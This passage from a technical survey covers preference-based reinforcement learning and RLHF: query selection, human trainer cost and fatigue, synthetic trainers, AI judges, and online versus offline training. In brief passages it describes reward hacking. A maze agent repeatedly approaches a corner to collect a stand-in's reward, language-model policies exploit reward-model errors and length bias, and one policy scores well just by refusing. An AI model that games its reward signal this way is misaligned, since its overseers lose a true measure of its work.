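Asking only about recent behaviour can prevent the trainer from correcting an early mistake. If an unlucky answer leads the cleaning robot to stop moving in spirals, no recent clip will show a spiral. Even so, performance fell when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of their clips from the whole buffer. They argue that random old clips reveal a better behaviour only by chance.

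*UBP2* (2026) searches old behaviour more selectively, ranking pairs across the whole replay buffer and favouring those with both a high predicted preference and an uncertain reward. Its agent plans ahead with a learned model of its surroundings, which may make it easier to return to an old behaviour the trainer turns out to like. *PB$^2$* (2025) instead trains a population of agents, so the trainer can compare clearly different behaviours even when all the clips are recent.

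When clips come only from the agent's last few attempts, they may be too similar. Hu and colleagues found that keeping only the last five attempts didn't always help, perhaps for this reason. Keeping 50 removed the benefit for the running four-legged robot, probably because many of the clips were out of date.

Clips can also be too different to compare usefully. If one shows a robot arm reaching for a door handle and the other shows it pulling the door open, the trainer may always prefer the second because it is closer to the goal. The agent then learns nothing from the comparison about how to reach or how to pull. *STAIR* (2025) calls this problem stage misalignment and compares clips from the same stage of a task. If a task has five equally long stages, random pairing matches stages only a fifth of the time. When the trainer's preference depends entirely on the stage, the number of extra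 comparisons that ordinary methods need can grow with the square of the number of stages.

### Choosing questions for language models

Active selection has also had mixed results with language models. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Random Is Hard to Beat* with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt and another AI system judged pairs of them. The active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward.

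Active choice didn't improve the model's win rate compared with random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help a fragile model with 2 billion parameters, which lost almost no accuracy on general tests. With random choice, the same model lost an average of about 10 to 12 percentage points because some runs collapsed. The researchers tried only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

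In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got much larger gains by choosing pairs of answers that differed greatly in quality. Their program chose two answers per prompt from a pool written by 30 language models, and an AI judge scored them. The researchers then used the pairs to fine-tune one language model and train a separate reward model. The table shows how much each improved on its starting benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

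| Pair chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that both look best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that looks best and one that looks worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. Compared with choosing pairs at random, asking about the most uncertain pairs therefore gave the reward model no clear benefit and made the language model worse. The two best rules for choosing pairs produced a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000.

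A pair with an obvious winner is useful here because the language model learns from the pair directly, and a good answer next to a bad one is a clearer example than two good ones. This seems to contradict the idea behind entropy, but that idea concerns the reward model, which learns little from such a pair.

Oh and colleagues' method also favoured large differences, so it may have done much worse because of where its answers came from. Answers from thirty models vary more in quality than answers from one. The larger gains may therefore not carry over to online feedback, where the trainer judges only what the current agent does.

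### Spreading the questions over training

The program also has to decide when to use its budget of comparisons. In the simplest version of a falling schedule like that of Christiano and colleagues, the rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps $T$ so far. If the rate is $k/T$, the number of comparisons between steps $a$ and $2a$ is

$$\int_a^{2a} \frac{k}{T}\,dT = k\ln 2,$$

whatever $a$ is. Steps 1 to 2 million then receive as many comparisons as steps 2 to 4 million, although the second stretch is twice as long.

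This rate would be infinite at step 0, so the researchers added a constant. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both made the rate roughly proportional to $1/(T + 5\text{ million})$. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 comparisons at the start and spread another 6,300 over 50 million steps. This works out to about 52 comparisons in the first 100,000-step cycle and 5 in the last. The first tenth of training gets 29% of the 6,300 comparisons, and the last tenth gets 4%.

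Early comparisons help the agent for the rest of training, but they leave fewer comparisons for catching problems that appear later. If the agent uses an exploit 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, this schedule gives the trainer about 17 chances to reject it in the first cycle but only one or two in the last.

The best balance is unclear. Ibarz and colleagues varied the total number of comparisons but kept the same schedule shape. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, some QPA agents at first learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, then stopped improving when the comparisons ran out. With more comparisons, spread over the whole of training, QPA often stayed ahead. Hu and colleagues changed both the number and the timing, so either could explain the improvement.

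### When people don't keep to the schedule

A synthetic trainer answers immediately, but people work in shifts and at different speeds. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues followed the planned schedule only approximately. The researchers attributed the simulated hopping robot's irregular progress to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

The agent keeps learning while the trainer is away, so a burst of comparisons covers only a narrow range of its behaviour. If a contractor made 1,000 comparisons in one sitting, a third of the 3,000 used to train the Atari reward model would be about how the agent played during that sitting. If nobody then worked overnight, the agent would train for hours on a reward model that had no data on its new behaviour.

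This may be one reason why human comparisons in the Atari games often worked only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues also suggest mistakes and inconsistency between contractors as causes, and their experiments don't separate the effects of the three. A program could limit the problem by basing the number of questions on the agent's steps instead of elapsed time, and by pausing the agent when answers fall too far behind. The trainer's breaks would then delay training, which the asynchronous design was meant to avoid.

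### Getting started

Choosing clips well is hardest at the beginning, when the agent acts at random and may produce nothing worth showing. If 1% of its clips show any progress, only about 2% of random pairs would match a clip that shows progress with one that doesn't, so the first 500 comparisons would include about ten useful ones.

Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games that require a lot of exploration. The researchers therefore had the agents first imitate demonstrations, which were recordings of an expert playing each game three to nine times, so that the trainer had reasonable play to judge from the start.

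Demonstrations greatly improved results in these two games and in Hero and Q*bert. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, helped significantly. The program could also create comparisons without asking anyone, by pairing each of the agent's early clips with an expert clip and marking the expert's as better. The 500 opening pairs contained 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 comparisons.

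Demonstrations can also hold an agent back. The expert was relatively poor at Enduro, and agents that started from the expert's recordings did worse than agents that didn't. In Breakout, the automatic comparisons hurt performance because the expert never used the best tactic, which is to break through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it. For some tasks, such as controlling a robot with an unfamiliar body, nobody can give a good demonstration.

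PEBBLE's opening period of exploration also gives the trainer more varied behavior to judge, and it needs no expert. But an agent needs more than varied behavior to complete a long sequence of correct moves, such as fetching a key and taking it to a door. Lee and colleagues tested exploration on simulated robots, whereas Ibarz and colleagues tested demonstrations on Atari games, so their results don't show which works better.

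*SENIOR* (2025) rewards the agent for visiting states that are both unfamiliar and similar to those the trainer has preferred, so the trainer's preferences guide exploration once there are some answers to learn from. *PrefO2O* (2026) prepares the agent on previously recorded data before online comparisons begin. It helped on robot-arm tasks and also on a walking robot, which moves very differently.

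## What a person in the loop costs

Choosing clips well reduces the number of comparisons a trainer has to make, but the trainer must also be available when the agent needs judgements, know enough to judge well and stay alert. A method can reduce one of these demands while increasing another. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, for example, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but they required an expert player.

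### Hours of attention

An Atari agent takes about 15 steps per second when the game runs at normal speed, so watching all 50 million steps of a training run would take 926 hours, or 23 forty-hour weeks. A person who judges 6,800 comparisons at about 4 seconds each needs 7.6 hours. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a slightly slower rate of 750 comparisons per hour, which gives 9.1 hours. At either rate, judging the comparisons takes about a hundredth of the time needed to watch the whole run.

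Simpler tasks need far fewer comparisons. In an experiment with *LEMUR*, two human trainers each compared 200 pairs of clips of a simulated running robot. Each spent less than 30 minutes in total over eight sessions, an average of less than 9 seconds per comparison. The trainers were the researchers themselves, so newcomers might need longer.

### People waiting for machines, and machines for people

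A trainer can't do nine hours of comparisons in one sitting, because most of the clips don't exist until the agent has trained further. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human trainers, people judged new clips about every six hours, and the agent completed about 12 of its 500 cycles in each interval. At that pace, a full run lasts about 250 hours and needs about 42 sittings of 12 minutes each, day and night. Someone on call for the whole run would spend 96% of the time waiting.

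If either the person or the machine has to wait, it should be the cheaper one. The computer that Christiano and colleagues rented in 2017 cost about $700 a month, or roughly $1 an hour, while the US minimum wage was $7.25. An Atari run took about a day and needed about five hours of comparisons. At that wage, keeping someone on call for 24 hours would have cost $174, compared with $36 for the five hours. Spreading the run over five days, with the machine idle between sessions, would have added only about $90 in rent. One trainer could also have served four runs at once.

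Live scoring limits an agent to a speed a person can follow, because the trainer has to watch while it acts. In the human experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the agents averaged about 55 steps per second, nearly four times normal speed, so live scoring would have required slowing them down.

### What an hour or a judgement costs

For Christiano and colleagues, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour and the run cost about $25 in computing. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as labour.

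Pay for this kind of work now varies widely. On December 5, 2026, the median advertised rate for people who train AI systems was $50 an hour on the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). At that rate, five hours of comparisons would cost $250, and watching a whole Atari run would cost $46,300. Many of these jobs require expertise that judging a video game doesn't. At the low end, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a study that paid people £9 (about $12) an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech. Five hours at that rate would cost $60. At the high end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports rates that would bring the cost to $2,000.

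The price of a judgement also depends on how long the material takes to read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to compare two language-model answers. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated a much higher price from a 2022 project in which people tried to provoke a language model into harmful answers.

| What the person judged | Cost per judgement |
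|---|---|
| Two short Atari clips, 2017 | $0.007 |
| One TikTok comment, 2026 | $0.083 |
| Two language-model answers, 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Two language-model answers, estimated from 2022 costs | $1.30 |

These prices don't all include the same things. The TikTok study cost £312 in total, but only £162 of that was for the main labelling sessions. The rest paid for a test, a pilot and the recruitment platform's fee.

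Human judgements can also be slow to arrive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained people, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. At that rate, 6,800 comparisons would take between 2 and 3.5 weeks. An agent that trains in a day would have to either wait or learn mostly from judgements of its earlier behaviour.

### GUIDE

The GUIDE study is the best evidence of what ordinary people can do in a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm and paid them $20 per session. Most earlier live-scoring studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the system's designers.

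Each person trained agents in three games:

- **Bowling.** The agent chooses where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction. It earns a point for each pin.
- **Find Treasure.** The agent searches a maze that it can see only in part. It gets 10 points for the treasure and loses 1 point per step.
- **Hide and Seek.** The agent chases a hider that follows fixed rules, with the same rewards as in Find Treasure.

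The person scored continuously with a mouse, and the program shifted each score back by 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other games. The researchers had chosen these delays by trying the system themselves. The program added the score to the game's own reward, and DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, learned from the sum. After ten minutes, the person stopped and a learned model supplied the scores for another ten.

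Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with DDPG and another standard algorithm, both trained on the game's reward alone, and with a version of Deep TAMER that could handle continuous actions. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it was up to 40 points higher than Deep TAMER's. The comparison with Deep TAMER is less fair, because Deep TAMER learned only from the person's scores while GUIDE also received the game's reward. The 30% is a gain over DDPG, although Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024) describes it as a gain over other human-guided methods.

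Human scores seem to have helped partly by making the agent explore. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents uncovered the maze faster than DDPG's, though DDPG later caught up on this measure.

GUIDE reached the performance of the ordinary algorithms in half their training time. In a 20-minute run, ten minutes of a person's attention therefore saved about ten minutes of machine time. That is a poor use of the person's time if the agent trains in a simulator that is cheap to run and would reach the same performance without help. Human feedback makes more sense for a physical robot, or when the agent has to learn quickly.

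Each person scored the agent for either 30 or 25 minutes, depending on the source. Zhang and colleagues report ten minutes of feedback per game, but Ji and Chen, who reused the recordings, report five minutes for Bowling and ten for each of the other two games. If everyone came for one session, the 50 trainers cost $1,000, or $40 to $48 per hour of scoring. That money also covered the time they spent on tests and breaks between games.

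### What a learned stand-in can replace

GUIDE trains a reward model while the person is scoring, and the model then replaces the person completely. To check that the model isn't just memorising, GUIDE holds back one in five of the agent's attempts and stops training the model when its predictions on those attempts get worse.

A stand-in for the person can score the agent all night without anyone present or watching, and it adds no new lapses of concentration. At GUIDE's rate of two scores a second, it would give 6,000 scores in 50 minutes, while a person gives 1,200 in ten minutes.

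But all 6,000 scores follow the standard the person held during those ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the person's scores were a fixed function of what the agent saw and did. If the person would later have expected more of the agent, the stand-in's scores would not reflect that.

The stand-in also can't recognise a new fault in the agent's behaviour. Suppose a trainer in Find Treasure gave 0.9 whenever the agent moved towards an unexplored part of the maze. After the trainer leaves, the agent learns to approach the same unexplored corner, back away and approach again. A person would soon stop rewarding this, but the stand-in may give 0.9 for every approach. The agent then loses only 0.1 points on each of those steps instead of 1, so it has little incentive to hurry. The 10 points for the treasure still give it an incentive to keep looking, but in a task without a reward of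 its own, nothing would correct the mistake.

The GUIDE experiment doesn't show how much the stand-in contributed. Zhang and colleagues checked its predictions on a few new examples, but didn't test what would have happened if the person had left without being replaced. Ji and Chen's stand-ins, which learned from comparisons, mostly did better than GUIDE's, so GUIDE's stand-in missed at least some of what people had conveyed.

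### Skill and fatigue

Some people train agents better than others. Before scoring, GUIDE's participants took six short cognitive tests, such as predicting where a moving ball would be a second later. People who ranked higher tended to train better agents (p = 0.001). The best predictors were two tests of mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together. This doesn't prove that spatial ability makes someone a better trainer, since people who tried harder on the tests may also have paid more attention to the agent.

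Selecting skilled people costs money too. If a designer pays 50 people $20 each and uses only the best 15, each of those 15 costs about $67.

Teaching trainers may be cheaper than selecting them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether people could learn to judge clips the way a reward model assumes. One group learned to compare the total reward in each clip, and another learned to compare regret, meaning how much reward the agent lost by not acting as well as it could. Agents that learned from the regret group's answers behaved near-optimally more often than agents that learned from people without this training. Teaching people to compare total reward led to comparatively poor results. The instructions given to trainers therefore have to suit the program that will learn from their answers, and writing those instructions takes expertise as well.

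Fatigue is harder to price because few studies measure it. Ibarz and colleagues found that people made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, but didn't report whether the rate rose as people got tired. A calculation gives a rough idea of what a rise would cost. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of answers are wrong at random, one answer conveys at most

$$1 + \epsilon\log_2\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

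bits of information. This is 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.53 bits at 10%. If tiredness doubled a trainer's errors from 5% to 10%, an hour of comparisons would be worth about 45 minutes of fresh ones. The loss could be greater in practice, because tired people may also make systematic mistakes, such as always choosing the clip on the left.

Mistaken answers hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at these rates to synthetic answers, performance dropped little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

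### Why most experiments use synthetic trainers

Even a modest experiment with human trainers takes many hours of their work. Testing two methods with six kinds of trainer, ten times for each combination, would take 120 runs. If each run needed 2,000 comparisons at 4 seconds each, people would have to work for about 267 hours to test a single task.

A synthetic trainer answers immediately and for free. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives scale and reproducibility as the reasons for using simulated feedback. Researchers can also measure success exactly, because they know the reward the synthetic trainer uses.

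The simplest synthetic trainer always chooses the clip with the higher total reward, which no person does. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a set of imperfect ones. They put $\beta R_i$ into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of clip $i$'s plain total reward, where $R_i$ can weight the clip's $H$ steps unequally:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_{i,t}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the trainer more consistent. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the end of the clip counts for more than the beginning.

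| Synthetic trainer | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the higher total |
| Noisy | Chooses by the formula with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so in a 50-step clip the first step counts 0.6% as much as the last |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Declares a tie if the totals are close |

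Noise mainly affects comparisons between clips with similar totals. If the totals differ by 0.1, the noisy trainer prefers the worse clip 48% of the time, but if they differ by 5, it does so only 0.7% of the time. The mistaken trainer is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. *Residual Reward Models* points out that no reward function can explain answers like these.

In B-Pref, PEBBLE and an on-policy method both did well when the trainer always answered correctly, but often did poorly when the trainer was noisy or made mistakes. On the four-legged walker, trainers who skipped questions or declared ties helped more than a perfect trainer, perhaps because a perfect trainer has to pick a winner even when the difference is meaningless.

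Researchers still use these error models. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to good/bad feedback on single clips by comparing each clip's score with a threshold. But B-Pref's simulated trainers are always available and have a fixed standard and a fixed error rate, so a method that does well with them may still fail with a person.

People may also not choose by adding up rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. Suppose a robot's reward at each step is its speed. In one clip it starts fast and brakes, with speeds of 5, 4 and 3. In the other it starts from rest and accelerates as hard as it can, with speeds of 0, 1 and 2. A synthetic trainer that adds up rewards prefers the first clip, by 12 to 3. A person may well prefer the second, because the robot did as well as it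 could from where it started. Regret was too hard to compute for the tasks in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study, so their synthetic trainer compared whole attempts instead of short clips.

### Where people did worse, and where they did better

In experiments that compared human trainers with simulated ones, people were mostly somewhat less effective. On the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones, which were computed from the task's true reward, to equally efficient. People did better than the synthetic trainer on Ant, a four-legged robot, because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but the bonus helped less. Each human result came from a single run, and one of the researchers was the trainer on two of the eight tasks.

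In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people did better than the synthetic trainer only in BeamRider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in most of the other games. In some games, people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped the agent in pointless repetition. In Q*bert, people missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the learned reward still matched the score well over longer stretches of play.

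The gap between human and synthetic feedback has been small in some recent work. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 75.5 with people and 78.6 with the synthetic trainer. Two sets from a walking robot account for the whole difference. In one of them, the score was 90.8 with people and 108.1 with the synthetic trainer. Because the recordings were fixed, nobody had to keep up with a changing agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about the drawbacks of live or online feedback.

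### AI models as judges

An AI judge is a general-purpose model that reads or watches two examples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. It doesn't need the true reward, as a synthetic trainer does, so designers can use it where nobody can write that reward down. Because it draws on knowledge from its earlier training, it can sometimes detect a fault that no trainer has yet seen, which GUIDE's stand-in can't do.

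AI judges are much cheaper than people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Human labels cost about 77 times as much each. The paper describes the gap as roughly tenfold, but that figure compares total bills for different numbers of comments.

To test the benefit of cheaper AI labels, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either existing human preference data or pairs that one AI model had written and another had judged. An AI-labelled pair cost 1 to 2 cents, so $100 bought at least 5,000 of them, compared with 76 human-labelled pairs. Almost all of the AI cost came from asking the judge about each pair 32 times in order to take the majority answer.

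AI-labelled data matched or beat human-labelled data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of data, and adding more sometimes made results worse. One model's win rate against reference answers fell from 88% to 79% at the highest budget for AI labels. With $13,000 of human-labelled data, two of the three models beat their best AI-trained versions at giving helpful answers, but none did at summarising.

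This result depends heavily on the assumed price of $1.30 per human pair, which Banerjee and colleagues varied only between $1.00 and $1.60. At the lowest price in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, $0.10, the 10,000 human pairs would have cost $1,000 instead of $13,000, and human data would have been competitive on helpfulness at the same budget. The human and AI data also contained different answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the quality of the judgements. An AI judge chose the winning answers and may have favoured models trained on AI preferences.

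To check that judge, two of the researchers each judged 50 of the same comparisons per task.

| Who agreed | Helpfulness | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The AI judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The AI judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, though with only 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by 12 points. The check covered only the model that scored the results, not the one that had labelled the training data. The labelling model gave the same answer in about 90% of its repeated votes, but asking it 32 times removes only random errors, not any bias the votes share.

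Robot behaviour is harder for AI to judge than text. *DAPPER* (2025) notes that vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, tend to be overconfident when they compare videos. *Preference VLM* (2025) found that such a model could not replace people on robot tasks alone, even with a filter for doubtful answers. The filter relied on a reward model already trained on the wrong answers, so it made the errors worse. Adapting the vision-language model with a limited number of human judgements made it reliable enough to use. The adapted model then reduced the need for new human judgements by 75%, but only on tasks similar to those people had already helped with.

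## Language models retrained in rounds on fresh human feedback

A language model can answer thousands of people at once, so its developers can collect feedback from paid raters or ordinary users instead of relying on one trainer who watches it all day. These people judge finished answers, often by choosing the better of two, and the developers retrain the model hours, days or weeks later.

Late feedback causes less trouble than in live scoring because each judgement is linked to a specific response, as it is with recorded clips. But it is harder to know whose standard the model is learning. A person who trains a robot alone may be inconsistent, but the designer can ask what they meant. A language model's judges may be contractors following instructions, or users who click a button only when an answer delights or annoys them.

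### A weekly round at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, retrained a 52-billion-parameter language model roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each round had four steps.

1. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote messages to the current model and saw two answers to each.
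2. They chose the more helpful and honest answer, and the conversation continued from there.
3. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models.
4. They trained new policies on those reward models and gave them to the crowdworkers for the next round.

In the fourth step, the policy keeps writing new answers and learns from the reward model's scores, with no people involved. The answers are new, but the scores are based on human judgements that are at least several days old.

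The rounds produced about 22,000 comparisons, or 4,400 a week. At about four comparisons per conversation, that is 1,100 conversations a week.

Training tends to make a model's answers more alike, so people have fewer differences to judge. The researchers partly countered this by showing people answers from several versions of the model at once. Even so, the choices became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on data from the first model, but only 67% on data from the weekly rounds.

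To test whether the newer comparisons helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy learned only from comparisons of the first model's answers. The other learned from an equal mixture of those comparisons, comparisons of answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

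People did all the judging, which is rare in this kind of experiment. But only a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds, and Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved as the project went on. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better judges. Meta's Llama 2 project also retrained in rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits both projects with significant gains, but notes that outsiders lacked full access to the data, models and training details.

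### Who the judges were

Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers selected crowdworkers by how well they wrote, expecting interesting writers to be good judges too. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. Two people would agree that often if each independently picked the better answer about 75% of the time, or if both judged carefully but wanted somewhat different things. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the disagreements came from mistakes or from different preferences.

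The question crowdworkers are asked also affects what the model learns. In a separate task, Bai and colleagues asked them to provoke the model into harmful answers and then choose the more harmful of the two. The reward model learned from these comparisons what to avoid, but saw few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, so a policy could score well just by refusing. The researchers planned to ask for the best answer in future, because collecting more data with the original question would not have supplied those examples.

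### Fresh answers without fresh judgements

In research on language models, "online" can mean either that people keep judging the model's latest answers, as at Anthropic, or that a frozen reward model scores them. Most controlled comparisons test the second arrangement, so they measure the value of fresh answers but not of fresh human judgements.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave an online and an offline method the same preference data. The offline method trained the policy directly on the recorded pairs of answers. The online method used those pairs to train a reward model, which then scored new answers as the policy generated them. In place of people, the study used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, much larger than the policy's 770 million.

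On all four datasets, the online method reached higher peak performance. It also generally did better when both policies had the same KL divergence from their starting point. Both policies eventually got worse as they exploited errors in what they had learned.

Fresh answers can help even without new human judgements, because they contain the policy's current mistakes. Suppose the policy has started to open 30% of its answers with a needless apology, and none of the recorded answers does this. Offline training then has no example of the apology to make less likely. A reward model may still give the apology a low score, because it has learned a general pattern about unhelpful openings.

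Tang and colleagues tested whether the online method won only because it covered more kinds of answer. They saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. On three of the datasets this was little better than ordinary offline training, but on the fourth, from a public chatbot comparison site, it did nearly as well as online training. Shuffling the answers made results worse only when it was heavy. A policy therefore seems to learn best from answers like those it would write now, though slightly older answers also work.

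Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how far out of date the answers can be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Meta Llama model while a separate copy of it wrote the answers. They replaced the copy with the latest version only after a set number of updates. When they replaced it every ten updates, the answers came from a copy up to nine updates out of date.

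The experiments used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of answers, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt. A program checked the maths answers, and a frozen reward model scored the answers to everyday requests. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training method | Updates between replacements | Maths accuracy | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
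|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | Never replaced | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, online | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, online | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In maths, replacing the copy every 100 updates worked as well as replacing it after every update. On everyday requests, every 100 updates was too infrequent. Replacing it every ten updates gave nearly the full benefit on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard. The gap on Arena-Hard may come from the judge, because an older version of GPT-4 scored the two models almost equally there, at 59.4 and 60.1.

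Fresh answers can also make training worse. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained models across languages, offline DPO raised the score by about 0.6, while online DPO left it within 0.2 of where it started. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the biases of a separate reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model, and their policy exploited its bias toward long answers, but online training still did much better than offline training. Whether fresh answers help may therefore depend on how accurate the reward model is on the particular task. One possible reason for the different results is that *CroCo*'s reward model was less accurate in less common languages.

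In a smaller experiment in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), online training did better than offline training. Offline win rates rose and then fell, a typical sign of reward hacking, while online results stayed steadier. The starting model generated all the "online" answers in a single round, so even one round of fresh answers may help.

### Updating after every 64 judgements

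Google DeepMind researchers refreshed the judgements as well as the answers. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model in four ways:

- **Offline.** The judge compares only the starting model's answers. The researchers then train a reward model, and finally the policy.
- **Periodic.** After every 25,600 comparisons, they retrain both models from their original versions on all the data so far, then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers.
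- **Online.** They update both models after every 64 comparisons.
- **Online with chosen questions.** The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge sees the pair on which 100 small reward models disagree most.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training for the same number of comparisons. The version with chosen questions did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what offline training achieved with 200,000.

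Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to how the policy learns from each pair of answers. If the reward model gives one answer a 60% chance of winning, the policy's usual signal is +0.1 for that answer and −0.1 for the other. The researchers added a small positive number to both. Adding 0.02, for example, would make the signals +0.12 and −0.08, so training encourages good answers slightly more than it discourages bad ones.

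The success of actively choosing questions seems to contradict Oh and colleagues, who found that active choice did no better than random choice. But they used DPO, which has no separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried methods without a reward model and couldn't make them competitive, so the benefit of choosing questions well may depend on having one.

Nobody has shown that people could produce the same gain. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback made all the choices and also measured the results. People would take longer. At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 comparisons take about 313 updates. If 64 people worked in parallel and the slowest took two minutes each time, the judging alone would take more than ten hours. This is feasible if 64 people are available at the same time.

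The paper also projects that a million online comparisons could match a billion offline ones. This projection assumes that the offline trend holds up to 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment used, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold gain.

### Training on answers from a slightly older policy

Even when judging answers takes no time, writing them can delay training. Suppose 64 processors each write one answer, 63 finish in a minute and the last takes ten. If training has to wait for the whole batch, the processors are idle 89% of the time on average. Lambert says this is a common problem with models that reason at length before answering.

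Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some processors generate answers while others update the policy. The drawback is staleness, the number of updates between the policy that generated an answer and the policy trained on it.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested how much staleness plain GRPO tolerates. A program marked each maths answer right or wrong. GRPO then subtracted the prompt's average mark from each answer's mark and divided the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

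The researchers varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers, and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The table shows when training collapsed, meaning the share of right answers suddenly dropped. Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave the same results.

| Learning rate | New copy every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
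|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Collapsed at 32 | Collapsed at 32 | Collapsed at 32 |
| 0.0000005 | Collapsed at 64 | Collapsed at 64 | Collapsed at 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | Collapsed at 160 | Collapsed at 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | Collapsed at 320 |

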